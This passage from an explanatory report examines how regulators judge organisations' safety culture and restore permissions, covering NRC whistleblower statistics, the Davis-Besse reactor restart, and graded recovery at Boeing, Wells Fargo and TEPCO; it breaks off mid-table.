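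Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her paper, gives details that support this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, but those that investigators also found in charts correlated at only 0.31. Another researcher, who had not seen the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

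With only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also could not distinguish how many errors people made from how many were discovered, so the study does not show that well-led units were safer. Still, the study shows that a hospital would be unwise to reward the unit with the fewest reported errors.

A much larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals and found the number of reports nearly useless for comparing hospitals. In 2011, hospital trusts' reports per admission had almost no correlation with their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were (−0.01). Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said the trust encouraged it (0.26), and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18).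 These correlations are weak, so a trust's reporting rate is also a poor measure of whether staff fear punishment.

The number of allegations also depends on how many people work at a site. At the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia, allegations from people on site fell from 28 in 2022 to five in 2023, according to the NRC. Construction was ending, so many of the people who might have complained had probably left.

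### Figures that help to interpret the count

It helps to know where people take their concerns. An employee who expects a fair hearing will usually try the company first, since it can fix the problem sooner. At Millstone, the totals moved in an encouraging direction:

| Period | Concerns raised with the NRC | Concerns raised with the company | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 71 | 96 | 57% |
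| 1997 | 74 | 199 | 73% |
| January and February 1998 | 10 | 47 | 82% |

The NRC received more allegations about Millstone in 1997 than about any other US nuclear plant, which on its own would suggest that the recovery was failing. But concerns raised with the company doubled, and the company confirmed about 55% of them in both years, according to Callan's figures. That share should have dropped if the new reports had mostly been trivial. The company was judging its own cases, so the 18 files that NRC staff checked are important support.

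Named reports are better evidence of trust than anonymous ones, because signing a report exposes an employee to punishment. If total reports rise and a growing share are signed, fear is probably declining. If the total rises but almost nobody signs, people may have noticed more hazards and still be afraid. A fall in anonymous reports is harder to interpret. Boeing employees, for example, doubted that the company's Speak Up system was anonymous, so few reports there would not have shown that they had few concerns.

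The time a company takes to resolve concerns matters because people also stop reporting when nothing happens. Employees at Davis-Besse did raise issues, but managers left many uncorrected for long periods. Howell and colleagues found more reporting where staff heard what had changed as a result, and *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a lack of feedback discouraged reports. A company can shorten its average resolution time by closing cases early, and NRC staff found one concern at Millstone that the company had closed prematurely. In two cases, they also checked that the company had made the correction it had promised, which few outsiders can do.

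The later careers of people who raised concerns are probably the best evidence, but companies rarely publish this information. Suppose 40 employees raised serious concerns over three years and eight of them (20%) have since left, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs. At that rate, you would expect four to leave, and chance alone would produce eight or more about 4% of the time. Retaliation could explain the difference, but so could unhappiness at work, which may make people more likely both to complain and to leave. Comparing pay, promotions and performance reviews before and after the concern would help to separate the two explanations.

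A company can also bring back someone who raised concerns. Paul Blanch, who had filed discrimination complaints at Millstone and left, returned as a consultant to its employee concerns programme, and every worker who remembered the dispute could see that he was back. But at an NRC meeting in 2000, Blanch said that most people who make such complaints end up banished from the industry.

### When the employer gives another reason

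Employers sometimes dismiss a person who raised concerns and say the dismissal was for something else. This may be true, since people who raise concerns can also be bad at their jobs. Some employees may raise a concern because they expect to be dismissed and hope it will protect them. But an employer that wants to retaliate will also give an unrelated reason, and most people's records contain something it could use. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a dismissal was retaliation, as with the dismissals at OpenAI discussed later.

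The NRC investigates a complaint only if the facts that the employee provides support four points:

1. The employee did something that the law protects, such as raising a safety concern.
2. The employer took action against the employee.
3. The people responsible for the action knew about the concern.
4. The concern was at least part of the reason for the action.

The fourth point, that the concern contributed to the employer's action, is usually the hardest to establish. Under the US law that protects nuclear workers, employees who complain to the Department of Labor have to show this. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This division of the burden is sensible because the employer has the personnel files.

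Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for late paperwork six weeks after she questioned a pump repair. Investigators would check whether anyone had complained about her paperwork before she questioned the repair, and what happened to colleagues who were just as late. They would also check whether the company followed its usual disciplinary steps and gave the same explanation throughout. The close timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of retaliation if her manager had started disciplining her before she raised the concern. If five colleagues were equally late and kept their jobs, the company's explanation becomes hard to believe.

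A review before dismissal, like the one Millstone introduced, helps because managers must state their reasons before there is a dispute. The owner of the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey set up a similar board in 2004 and had it review promotions and transfers as well. Reviewing those decisions is useful because a manager can retaliate by quietly passing someone over.

Official findings of retaliation are too rare to show much about how one plant treats its employees. Of the reactor discrimination concerns that the NRC received in 2024, 41% met the four-part test. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the 2024 concerns, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the closed cases that had met the test, 83% ended because the employee withdrew the complaint. Some employees may have withdrawn because their cases were weak, and others to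 avoid a long fight. A company with no findings against it may therefore have treated its employees well, or its employees may have dropped their complaints.

Penalties against individual managers are even harder to impose. An NRC official explained at the 2000 meeting that the agency has to show both that discrimination occurred and that it was deliberate. Blanch objected that the NRC can cite a company for an inadvertent error but not the manager who made it.

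### Fear inside the regulator

Lochbaum argues that the NRC has the same problem it looks for at power plants. Between 2010 and 2015, the share of its staff who said they could not report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal rose from 8% to 13%. The agency had intervened at Davis-Besse when 7% of workers said they could not raise concerns without fear. About three-quarters of the NRC's senior and middle managers had a positive opinion of its procedures for handling disagreement, compared with fewer than half of its other staff.

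NRC employees can refuse to sign a document they disagree with. Of those who formally did so in 2013, 75% felt their performance reviews suffered, 63% said they were excluded from work activities as a result, and 25% reported verbal abuse by managers. These percentages match six, five and two people out of eight, so the group may have been that small.

The comparison with power plants is also rough, since the surveys asked different questions and the NRC did not act on survey percentages alone. Comparing the NRC with other federal agencies would better show whether it is unusually bad. That comparison matters less for deciding whether the NRC has a problem, because an inspector who is afraid to contradict a manager may let a dangerous plant keep running.

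In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of the problem, Pedersen (2018), *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns*. Renee Pedersen, who wrote it, had managed the agency's programmes for staff with differing views, and choosing someone with her experience counts in the agency's favour. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, took the study as confirmation of the earlier criticism. But when somebody requested the study under freedom of information law, the NRC withheld all of it and released only part of the covering memo. The agency may have had legal grounds for this, but outsiders could not check what it had learnt or whether it acted on it.

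In 2025, for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, Lutz and Cole held a workshop and interviews with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. Their recommendations included changes to how the NRC handles differing professional opinions.

Federal law now requires agencies to judge supervisors partly on how they protect whistleblowers. The NRC must tell Congress each year how many supervisors failed to meet this standard, and it sent its latest report in June 2026. A low number is as hard to interpret as a low number of allegations at a power plant, because the managers who decide whether a supervisor has failed may be the ones staff are afraid to contradict.

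## How a nuclear regulator decided to trust an operator again

Surveys, interviews, past decisions and complaints can all mislead, so a regulator judging a plant must combine them. The NRC did this at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it kept shut for two years. It published much of its reasoning, so outsiders can see which evidence changed its mind.

### Corrosion at a plant with good ratings

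In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid that covers the reactor. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated. According to its report, *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes that pass through the lid, probably for several years. The acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was starting to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

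The NRC had rated the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, a "good performer" throughout the years when the corrosion was probably growing, so it had inspected the plant less. Its inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but did not recognise what they meant. In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March, and the two sides compromised on mid-February.

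In its own analysis, which the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) quotes, the company blamed a "production focus established by management" combined with doing the minimum that the rules required. Staff had left some of the acid on the lid and had not traced its source, although the plant's corrosion programme required them to remove the acid and find where it came from. The account was frank, but the company wrote it when it needed the NRC's permission to run the reactor, so frankness was also in its interest.

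### The restart checklist

Within a week or so of the discovery, the company had agreed not to restart without the NRC's approval. In the spring of 2002 the NRC set up an oversight panel to coordinate its inspections, and in August the panel issued a restart checklist. After three revisions it had 31 items in seven groups:

| Group | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 2 | Why the organisation missed the corrosion |
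| Equipment | 6 | The replacement lid, which came from a cancelled plant in Michigan |
| Safety programmes | 9 | The system for recording and correcting problems |
| Organisation and human performance | 2 | Whether the corrections to management had worked |
| Readiness for restart | 4 | Whether the operating crews were ready |
| Licensing | 7 | Exceptions to engineering codes for the new lid |
| Earlier commitments to the NRC | 1 | A public meeting on readiness |

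Equipment items were relatively easy to settle. The company brought the reactor system up to its normal pressure and temperature and checked the new lid for leaks, and NRC inspectors watched a test of how quickly the control rods went in. Item 4.b, on whether the corrections to management had worked, was much harder to settle because no physical test could show this.

For the questions about management, the NRC planned three phases of inspection:

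1. **Cause.** Had the company understood why its organisation failed? In February 2003 the NRC decided that the first analyses were too narrow, because they could have missed contributing causes in engineering and at head office. The company did further studies.
2. **Correction.** Had it chosen suitable corrections and made them? The NRC accepted the wider analysis and the planned corrections in July 2003.
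3. **Effect.** Were the corrections working, and could the company tell whether they were? This phase lasted from March to December 2003.

The phases depend on each other. If the company had blamed only the engineers who inspected the lid, it could have retrained them all and measured excellent results without reducing the pressure from senior managers.

### The outside evaluation of April 2003

The company had promised an independent evaluation of its safety culture and hired a consultancy to do it. The consultants visited in February 2003, and their report, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), appeared in April. They used five methods:

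- They studied documents and the organisation chart to learn how information moved between departments.
- They surveyed the permanent staff, of whom 661 out of 830 (80%) replied.
- They interviewed 88 people for about an hour each.
- They asked the same people to rate the plant on scales whose points describe particular kinds of behaviour.
- They observed more than 50 activities, such as shift handovers and planning meetings, using checklists.

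The consultants looked for five characteristics, including clear accountability for safety and a habit of learning from experience, and concluded that none was yet clearly evident. Managers believed more strongly than other staff that the organisation valued attention to safety, a gap the consultants had not typically seen at other nuclear plants where staff took the same survey. Many employees still heard mixed messages about safety and production. For example, they described being told to tighten and test valves when they would have preferred to repack them.

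Some of the most useful evidence came from watching meetings. Senior managers did most of the talking when they were present, and junior staff rarely offered information or challenged an assumption. People exchanged more information when the senior managers were absent. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since few people would think to report it.

The evaluation also recorded decisions that reflected well on the company. The company had removed a large structure from inside the reactor vessel to make sure the vessel was clean, and FirstEnergy had paid for everything the plant's managers requested for the restart. These decisions were expensive, but a company that only wanted to restart the plant might have done the same.

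### How the regulator tested the company's tools

In its report on the third phase, the NRC (2004) explained that it wanted to test the methods that the company and its consultants used to assess the plant's culture, and to check their findings independently, rather than measure the culture from scratch. The NRC had not yet published its list of ten traits and had few guidelines of its own for judging safety culture, so it relied mostly on international ones. Its team included two consultants who had worked on the recovery at Millstone.

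The team interviewed 39 randomly chosen workers, covering every department, as well as 20 supervisors and managers. It watched shift handovers, morning meetings and the sessions where managers told their staff about survey results. It read all the available files of the plant's employee concerns programme.

FirstEnergy had chosen the people the consultants interviewed, which the NRC called a missed opportunity to make the evaluation more independent. But the NRC's own randomly chosen interviewees gave much the same answers, department by department, and the results of the consultants' other methods were consistent with their interviews. The NRC therefore accepted the consultants' findings. It would have had much less reason to accept them without its own sample.

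The complaint files also showed that more than ten people had separately complained that somebody was discouraging workers from writing condition reports, the forms on which staff record problems. The concerns programme investigated each complaint by itself, found none substantiated and never examined why so many people were complaining about the same thing. Any one complaint could have been mistaken, but so many similar ones were much harder to dismiss.

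### Why an average could hide a serious problem

FirstEnergy also had its own procedure for deciding whether its culture was fit for a restart. Managers from the site's 21 organisational groups met for two to four days and rated dozens of attributes red, yellow, white or green, where green was best. They then combined these into ratings for broader criteria, and those into ratings for three areas: policy, plant management and individuals.

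When the NRC's team asked how managers combined the ratings, the company produced a scoring system based on simple averages. The team objected that this could mix serious problems with trivial ones and lead to a wrong recommendation to restart. An invented example shows why. Suppose red scores 1, yellow 2, white 3 and green 4, and two plants rate how their departments respond when something looks wrong:

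| Department | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 3 |
| Engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Training | 3 | 4 |
| Human resources | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** |

Both plants are rated white. But at Plant B, the people who carry on when something looks wrong are the ones running the reactor, and good habits in human resources don't make up for that.

Averaging hides a red rating more when there are more departments and more rounds of averaging. If operations is red and the other 20 groups are green, the average is 3.86, which rounds to green. If managers then average that figure with five other criteria that are fully green, they get 3.98, and the red rating barely affects the result.

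The NRC's team saw a related fault in how the attributes were chosen, because some subjects appeared in several attributes and others in only one or two. For example, few attributes covered learning from events at other plants, which was one of the things that had gone wrong at Davis-Besse, so a plant could do badly at this and hardly lower its score.

As a remedy, the company agreed to discuss each rating and explain the result in writing, rather than let the worst rating decide. Using the worst rating would have been simple and cautious, but a single minor problem could have blocked a restart, and managers would have had a strong reason never to rate anything red. Discussing the ratings let managers give more weight to what mattered, but it relied on the judgement of people who wanted to restart. The NRC accepted the procedure only if the company kept the written explanations and added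 surveys of ordinary staff, who had no direct say in the managers' ratings.

The company had also defined yellow as good enough for a restart, provided it dealt with the problem promptly. The NRC's team thought some descriptions of yellow were too lenient, and the company tightened many of them.

### The survey that kept the culture item open

The staff surveys soon proved useful. In November 2003 the company repeated its March survey of whether staff felt able to raise safety concerns. Staff in operations, plant engineering and quality assurance, and to a lesser extent in maintenance, answered some questions more negatively than they had in March. Those questions concerned retaliation, production taking priority over safety, whether condition reports achieved anything, and management's involvement.

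By then, the NRC had concluded that the corrections were having a positive effect overall. It had found no violations in this phase and considered the survey a good tool. But in December its inspectors told the company they could not recommend closing item 4.b until they understood the decline.

Employees had reason to give answers that would help the plant restart, so worse answers were stronger evidence of a problem than better answers would have been of an improvement. The worse answers came from the departments that operate, maintain and check the reactor, and a site-wide average could have made the decline there look smaller.

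But the survey could not show what was wrong. The company hired a team, which held group interviews in the last week of December with everyone available from the affected departments. The team reported five causes: long hours, an unrealistic work schedule, poor communication, remarks by managers, and a large number of condition reports because staff had to write one for even minor problems.

The NRC then held 75 individual and six group interviews of its own, mostly in the affected departments, with the training department included for comparison. The NRC (2004) did not consider the company's team fully independent, because some members had done other work for FirstEnergy, but it judged the team's findings broadly right.

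The company's team had described long hours, but the staff the NRC interviewed said they were exhausted. Some were scheduling critical jobs early in the day, or asking colleagues to check their work, because they were afraid of making mistakes when tired. Their managers did not know. Overtime records supported the staff's accounts, showing that weeks of 72 hours or more were common in operations, maintenance and radiation protection in the second half of 2003. The exhaustion matters because shorter hours may not be enough if people are already worn out.

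Staff had also seen some of management's improvements as threats. After problems during a test in the autumn, managers rearranged the operating crews without explaining why, and some employees took it as retaliation. The NRC noted that people spoke less favourably about management than they had in May.

### Why the NRC approved the restart

Despite these findings, the panel closed item 4.b on 5 February 2004. The NRC's team had found that the people it interviewed were strongly focused on safety and generally thought management gave safety concerns the highest priority. It had found no failures in the plant's work that it could attribute to the decline in morale. It judged that the company understood the causes and had made adequate immediate corrections.

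The team concluded that the corrections at Davis-Besse gave "reasonable assurance" against a repeat of the conditions that had led to the corrosion. It did not conclude that the plant had a strong safety culture. Reasonable assurance is a lower standard, but probably the right one for a restart, because a regulator that waited for an excellent culture might never let some ordinary plants run.

There was little evidence, though, that the latest corrections had worked. The company announced shorter hours on 20 January, only 16 days before the panel closed the item. It planned to check in the second quarter of the year whether its corrections had been effective, but the restart came before then. The third phase was therefore unfinished for the problems revealed by the November survey when the NRC gave its approval.

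Other events also delayed the restart. On 23 November 2003, FirstEnergy told the NRC that the plant, its programmes and its people were ready to operate safely once a few remaining jobs were done. The two sides planned to meet about the restart on 18 December, but postponed the meeting to February after equipment failed, operating problems came to light and two NRC teams raised concerns. The NRC treated the premature claim of readiness as further evidence that the company was bad at assessing itself. A later inspection team watched the plant around the clock and saw no significant problems.

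On 8 March 2004 the NRC approved the restart. A federal investigation into possible wrongdoing was still under way, but NRC staff had reviewed its results so far and saw no need for immediate action.

### Five years of outside assessments

The approval came with an order that changed the plant's licence. The company had to hire outside organisations every year for five years to assess the plant's operations, engineering, system for correcting problems, and safety culture. Ninety days before each assessment, it had to tell the NRC who the assessors were and what they would examine. Within 45 days of the end of the assessment, it had to submit all the results, with plans for dealing with any problems. It also had to shut down the plant partway through the next operating cycle and inspect the reactor vessel for leaks.

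The order addressed the company's inability to see its own problems, which had let the corrosion grow. It was also more useful than a longer shutdown in one respect, because nobody could observe how managers chose between production and safety until the reactor was earning money again.

The first results were mixed. The NRC (2004) reported that, in the summer of 2004, inspectors found that many groups saw more emphasis on safety than before. But two incidents had made some people in operations and maintenance less willing to report their own errors or challenge senior managers. In one, a technician reported a mistake in a voltage reading. Managers removed all three technicians involved from the site during the investigation and later disciplined two. Many employees wrongly believed the company had fired the one who reported the mistake. A company committee had foreseen that people might misunderstand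 and recommended a written explanation, but the explanation contained too little information and reached too few people. The NRC still judged the plant fit to keep operating.

The first required culture assessment came that November, with the same methods and leader as the one in February 2003. According to the report, included in *Resubmittal of Redacted Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) from the operator, FENOC, the culture "had not significantly changed" since February 2003, and some values and attitudes may have slightly declined. In one example, a warehouse worker refused a delivery of steel plates because they had arrived on broken pallets and he could not unload them safely. His supervisor later told him he had been wrong to refuse them because this delayed a project by 24 hours.

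This result is hard to reconcile with the NRC's earlier view that the corrections had improved the culture. The culture may have improved during 2003 and then slipped back. The NRC may also have given too much credit to new programmes, such as the concerns office, that had not yet changed how people thought. The first evaluation took place a year after the discovery, when the company had already replaced many managers, so neither assessment can show how the culture compared with 2001.

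The assessors also found the company's own annual report on its safety culture generally less insightful than their findings. FirstEnergy had now overrated or failed to understand its own condition several times, so the NRC had been right not to rely on its self-assessments.

During the first three years, the NRC also did its own culture assessments to check the outside assessors' work. By 2009 it had reviewed 20 outside assessments, four for each year. The last round, in 2008, found performance adequate in all four areas. In September 2009 the NRC's *Completion of Requirements of 2004 Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009) concluded that the company had met the order and, based on trends in the outside assessments and the NRC's own inspections, that the plant's performance had improved over the five years.

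The order required the company to commission assessments, report the results and plan its response, but it set no minimum result. The company could do all this even if its culture did not improve, as it apparently had not in 2004. Meeting the order is therefore weak evidence of a real safety culture. The NRC's conclusion about the five-year trend is better evidence, although the closing letter contains no figures that would let outsiders judge the size of the improvement.

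### Which evidence changed a decision

When evidence changed a decision, it was usually unfavourable evidence. The narrow first analyses led to more studies, the worse survey answers kept item 4.b open for several more weeks, and the problems of December 2003 delayed the restart and helped to justify the five-year order. The NRC also needed favourable evidence to close each item, but much of it concerned programmes that the company had to set up to restart the reactor.

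Asking for the survey results by department and question took little effort and proved decisive. Random interviews took more effort but showed the NRC how far it could rely on the company's consultants. The company was willing to hand over the detailed results of an unflattering survey, which helped the NRC and counts somewhat in the company's favour. But it did not enter the decline into its own system for correcting problems until the NRC pointed out that the decline was important.

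### What critics said

GAO published its report in May 2004, two months after the restart. It concluded that the NRC should have prevented the corrosion and that its process for letting the plant delay the 2001 inspection lacked credibility. The NRC had used guidance meant for a different kind of decision and barely documented its reasons. Its risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted.

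GAO also found that the NRC had no plans to fix general weaknesses in how it spotted early signs that a plant was deteriorating, decided when to shut one down, and monitored what operators did after an incident. CBS News reported that the auditors faulted the NRC for not making plant owners cultivate a safety culture. The NRC rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, one on finding problems earlier and the other on guidance for shutdowns. The NRC (2004) had already complained that a draft of the report was not balanced.

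GAO's report gives outsiders reason to want evidence beyond the NRC's own judgement, because the NRC, which vouched for FirstEnergy in 2004, had earlier rated it a good performer while the lid corroded. The NRC's work during the shutdown was far more thorough and better documented than those ratings, which partly answers this worry. GAO did not review the decision to restart, so its report is not evidence that the decision was wrong.

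Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor* opposed giving the company another chance, arguing that both FirstEnergy and the NRC had shown little or no safety culture. The advocacy group pointed out that Davis-Besse had also shut down in 1985, after a serious problem with its cooling system. A second serious failure at the same plant is a fair reason to start with a lower estimate of its safety culture, though the two were 17 years apart.

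According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC fined the company more than $5 million for what had happened, the agency's largest fine at that time, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations about the agency's oversight, and the NRC's chairman later said that the agency had implemented them.

### What the plant's later record can show

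The lack of a disaster after the restart is weak evidence that the recovery was real. Suppose a careless operator had a 1 in 50 chance each year of another failure as serious as the corrosion, and a careful one had a 1 in 500 chance. The careless operator would still have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without such a failure, compared with 99% for the careful operator, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

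Outsiders can learn more from smaller events, but the evidence from these is mixed. In August 2007, more than three years after the restart and while the outside assessments were still going on, the NRC stepped in again with another order, the *Confirmatory Order* (2007), which covered all the company's nuclear plants. The NRC later reviewed the "regulatory sensitivity" training that followed, and whether the nuclear company promptly heard about matters that could affect the plants. In April 2009, though, NRC inspectors judged that the plant's system for correcting problems, one of the main failures of 2002, was generally working well.

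*Ohio Davis-Besse Reactor Moves Step Closer To New License* (DiSavino, 2013) reports that NRC staff found no safety reason to refuse the plant another 20 years of operation. In 2016 the company and the NRC went to mediation over an apparent violation involving a reactor operator's medical reporting. The company had already dealt with the operator and made all its other licensed operators read the rules (Federal Register, 2016). Any plant might have a case like this, so it is weak evidence about the plant's safety culture.

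The closest thing to a repeat of the original test came in 2010, when tubes in the replacement lid also cracked. According to the NRC, the company's examinations caught the cracks early enough that they did not threaten the plant's safety, and the company repaired them. That is clearly better than what happened before 2002. But the NRC had required more extensive examinations of reactor lids after the corrosion was discovered, so an operator that only followed the rules would probably have found the cracks too.

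## Returning permissions in steps: aviation, banking and nuclear power in Japan

In a single decision, the NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart its reactor, and it then required outside assessments for five years. Under graded restoration, a regulator instead returns permissions in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. If the regulator has misjudged the company, a small step does less harm than a large one. The steps also expose the company gradually to the pressure of normal business, which matters because a factory that builds 38 aircraft a month carefully may start to cut corners at 47.

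Regulators in aviation, banking and nuclear power have recently overseen long recoveries at three companies, using at least part of this method. Each regulator withheld something so valuable that the company had equally strong reasons to improve and to appear to have improved.

### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. The FAA then capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It said it would not approve an increase until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality control problems (statement quoted in Runway Girl Network, 2025).

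In February the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told Boeing to write a comprehensive plan, which the FAA (2024) called necessary to "reset the safety culture at Boeing". The plan included six measures of how well production was going, such as hours of rework, shortages of parts, and unfinished jobs that moved down the line with the aircraft. The FAA planned to review Boeing's figures every week and its progress every month. But Whitaker did not name any figures that Boeing had to reach, or a date (AviationPros, *FAA Keeps Cap on Boeing 737 Max Production as Safety Concerns Persist*), so outsiders knew only that Boeing had to satisfy the FAA.

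Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told a Senate committee in April 2025 that the company would not raise output unless its production system was stable, according to Fortune (2025). The FAA allowed an increase to 42 a month in October 2025, 21 months after the accident. In May 2026 Boeing passed the capstone review, the FAA's final review for an increase to 47. According to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*, Boeing had tested its production system at that rate beforehand, and FAA inspectors had examined the production lines. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), Ortberg called all the performance indicators "very positive", which is hard to interpret without the figures.

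Reports differ on whether a cap still existed by then. According to Shafaqna's *Boeing's new step to boost production* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, the FAA removed it in October 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* put the cap at 42 a month in May 2026. The difference matters little as long as Boeing goes through an FAA review before each increase. Boeing plans to reach 52 a month early in 2027.

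Ortberg also acknowledged that the factory in Renton, Washington, could not build 57 aircraft a month with the company's current safety and quality processes, although Boeing had once hoped it would. Boeing is adding a production line in nearby Everett instead. Paying for another line is better evidence of its priorities than a promise not to rush. But Boeing had been working on the line since 2023, before the accident, so it may have wanted the line anyway.

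The FAA separately returned Boeing's permission to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that finished aircraft are safe to operate. Boeing's staff used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA took the task back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks, while FAA staff issued them in the other weeks. For eight months, the two sides' findings about production quality were comparable, so the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

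This test was better designed than most because it included a comparison. If Boeing's staff had been passing aircraft that the FAA would have stopped, they should have reported fewer faults than the FAA did. But the FAA's announcement gave no counts, so readers can't tell how much leniency the test could have detected. Suppose the FAA recorded 200 faults in its weeks. If Boeing's staff overlooked a third of such faults, they would have recorded about 133, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. If they overlooked a tenth, they would have recorded about 180, which chance could easily explain. Boeing's staff presumably also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the test can't show how strict they will be once there are no FAA weeks to compare with theirs.

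The FAA certified the smallest 737 MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026. It cleared the largest, the MAX 10, in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). These approvals mainly concern the aircraft's design, so they are weak evidence of how carefully Boeing builds it. The FAA is keeping inspectors at Boeing's factories, where their work includes assessing the company's safety culture (FAA, 2026).

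### The limit on Wells Fargo's assets

Employees of the US bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve (2018) also announced that the bank would replace four directors, and it made every current director sign the order.

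The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied the limit to the average of two successive quarters, so the bank could exceed it briefly if its assets were lower in the quarter before. To get the limit lifted, Wells Fargo had to:

1. submit plans, within 60 days, for stronger oversight by its board and better management of compliance and operational risk;
2. receive written notice that the Federal Reserve accepted the plans;
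3. carry them out;
4. complete an independent review, by experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve, and satisfy the Federal Reserve with the result.

Once the improvements were part of everyday business, the bank had to commission another independent review of their "efficacy and sustainability". This review was the better test of lasting change, but the order did not require the bank to complete it before growing again.

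The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the earlier review. The bank seems to have missed it by about six years. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a news report that the bank sent the Federal Reserve a crucial review in September 2024. After studying the outside assessments and doing its own, the Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Governor Michael S. Barr (2025) credited the efforts of the bank's managers and board, along with strict supervision, and warned that all of these would have to continue. The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the bank had completed both reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026).

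By one measure, the cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in profits, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*. That is more than $5 billion a year, about what the bank earned in the last quarter of 2025. Even a bank with no interest in better controls would have spent heavily to remove the cap, so Wells Fargo's spending on reform is weak evidence of its priorities.

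The bank's behaviour since then is more useful evidence. The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending* reports that loans in its corporate and investment banking business rose 14% in the last three months of 2025. Executives also indicated they were more willing to lend to customers with lower credit scores. The Federal Reserve had just permitted growth, and growth isn't a bad sign in itself. But according to the 2018 order, the bank's troubles came from pursuing growth without adequate controls, so its controls must now work in the conditions in which they failed before. Wack (2026), in *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase*, reports that Scott Powell, the executive hired to help fix the bank's regulatory problems, is to become chief risk officer. This is mildly encouraging, because the bank could have let that expertise go once the restrictions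 ended.

### TEPCO's fitness to run a reactor

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. When TEPCO sought permission to restart two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the other side of Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) checked the equipment and also considered whether the company was fit to operate a nuclear plant.

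In 2017 TEPCO's president gave the NRA a set of commitments, including promises to finish the clean-up at Fukushima and not to put profit before safety. The NRA judged the company fit that December, and the commitments later became part of the plant's binding safety rules. That made them enforceable, but they were still statements about priorities that any operator wanting to restart its reactors would have made.

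In September 2020, an employee entered a control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa using a colleague's identity card. The NRA also found that equipment for detecting intruders had broken down in several places and that TEPCO's substitute measures were inadequate. In April 2021, the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The ban would last until the plant again qualified for the normal level of inspection.

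The NRA's staff carried out more than 4,000 hours of additional inspections. By May 2023 they were satisfied with 23 of the 27 items they were checking, but the NRA kept the ban in place because of the other four. One of these was whether TEPCO had a way to sustain its improvements. The NRA lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after also reviewing TEPCO's fitness again and finding no reason to change its 2017 conclusion.

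TEPCO then needed local political consent, which the Niigata Prefecture assembly gave in December 2025. The company planned to restart the No. 6 reactor in stages, raising it to about half power, carrying out checks, and then going higher. It also planned to shut the reactor down temporarily to inspect equipment that had been idle for almost 14 years, and it needed final confirmation from the NRA before commercial operation.

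Several things went wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | A setting error prevents an alarm on the control rods from sounding, and TEPCO postpones the restart by a day |
| 21 January | The reactor starts, but an alarm soon goes off during the withdrawal of control rods, and TEPCO halts it |
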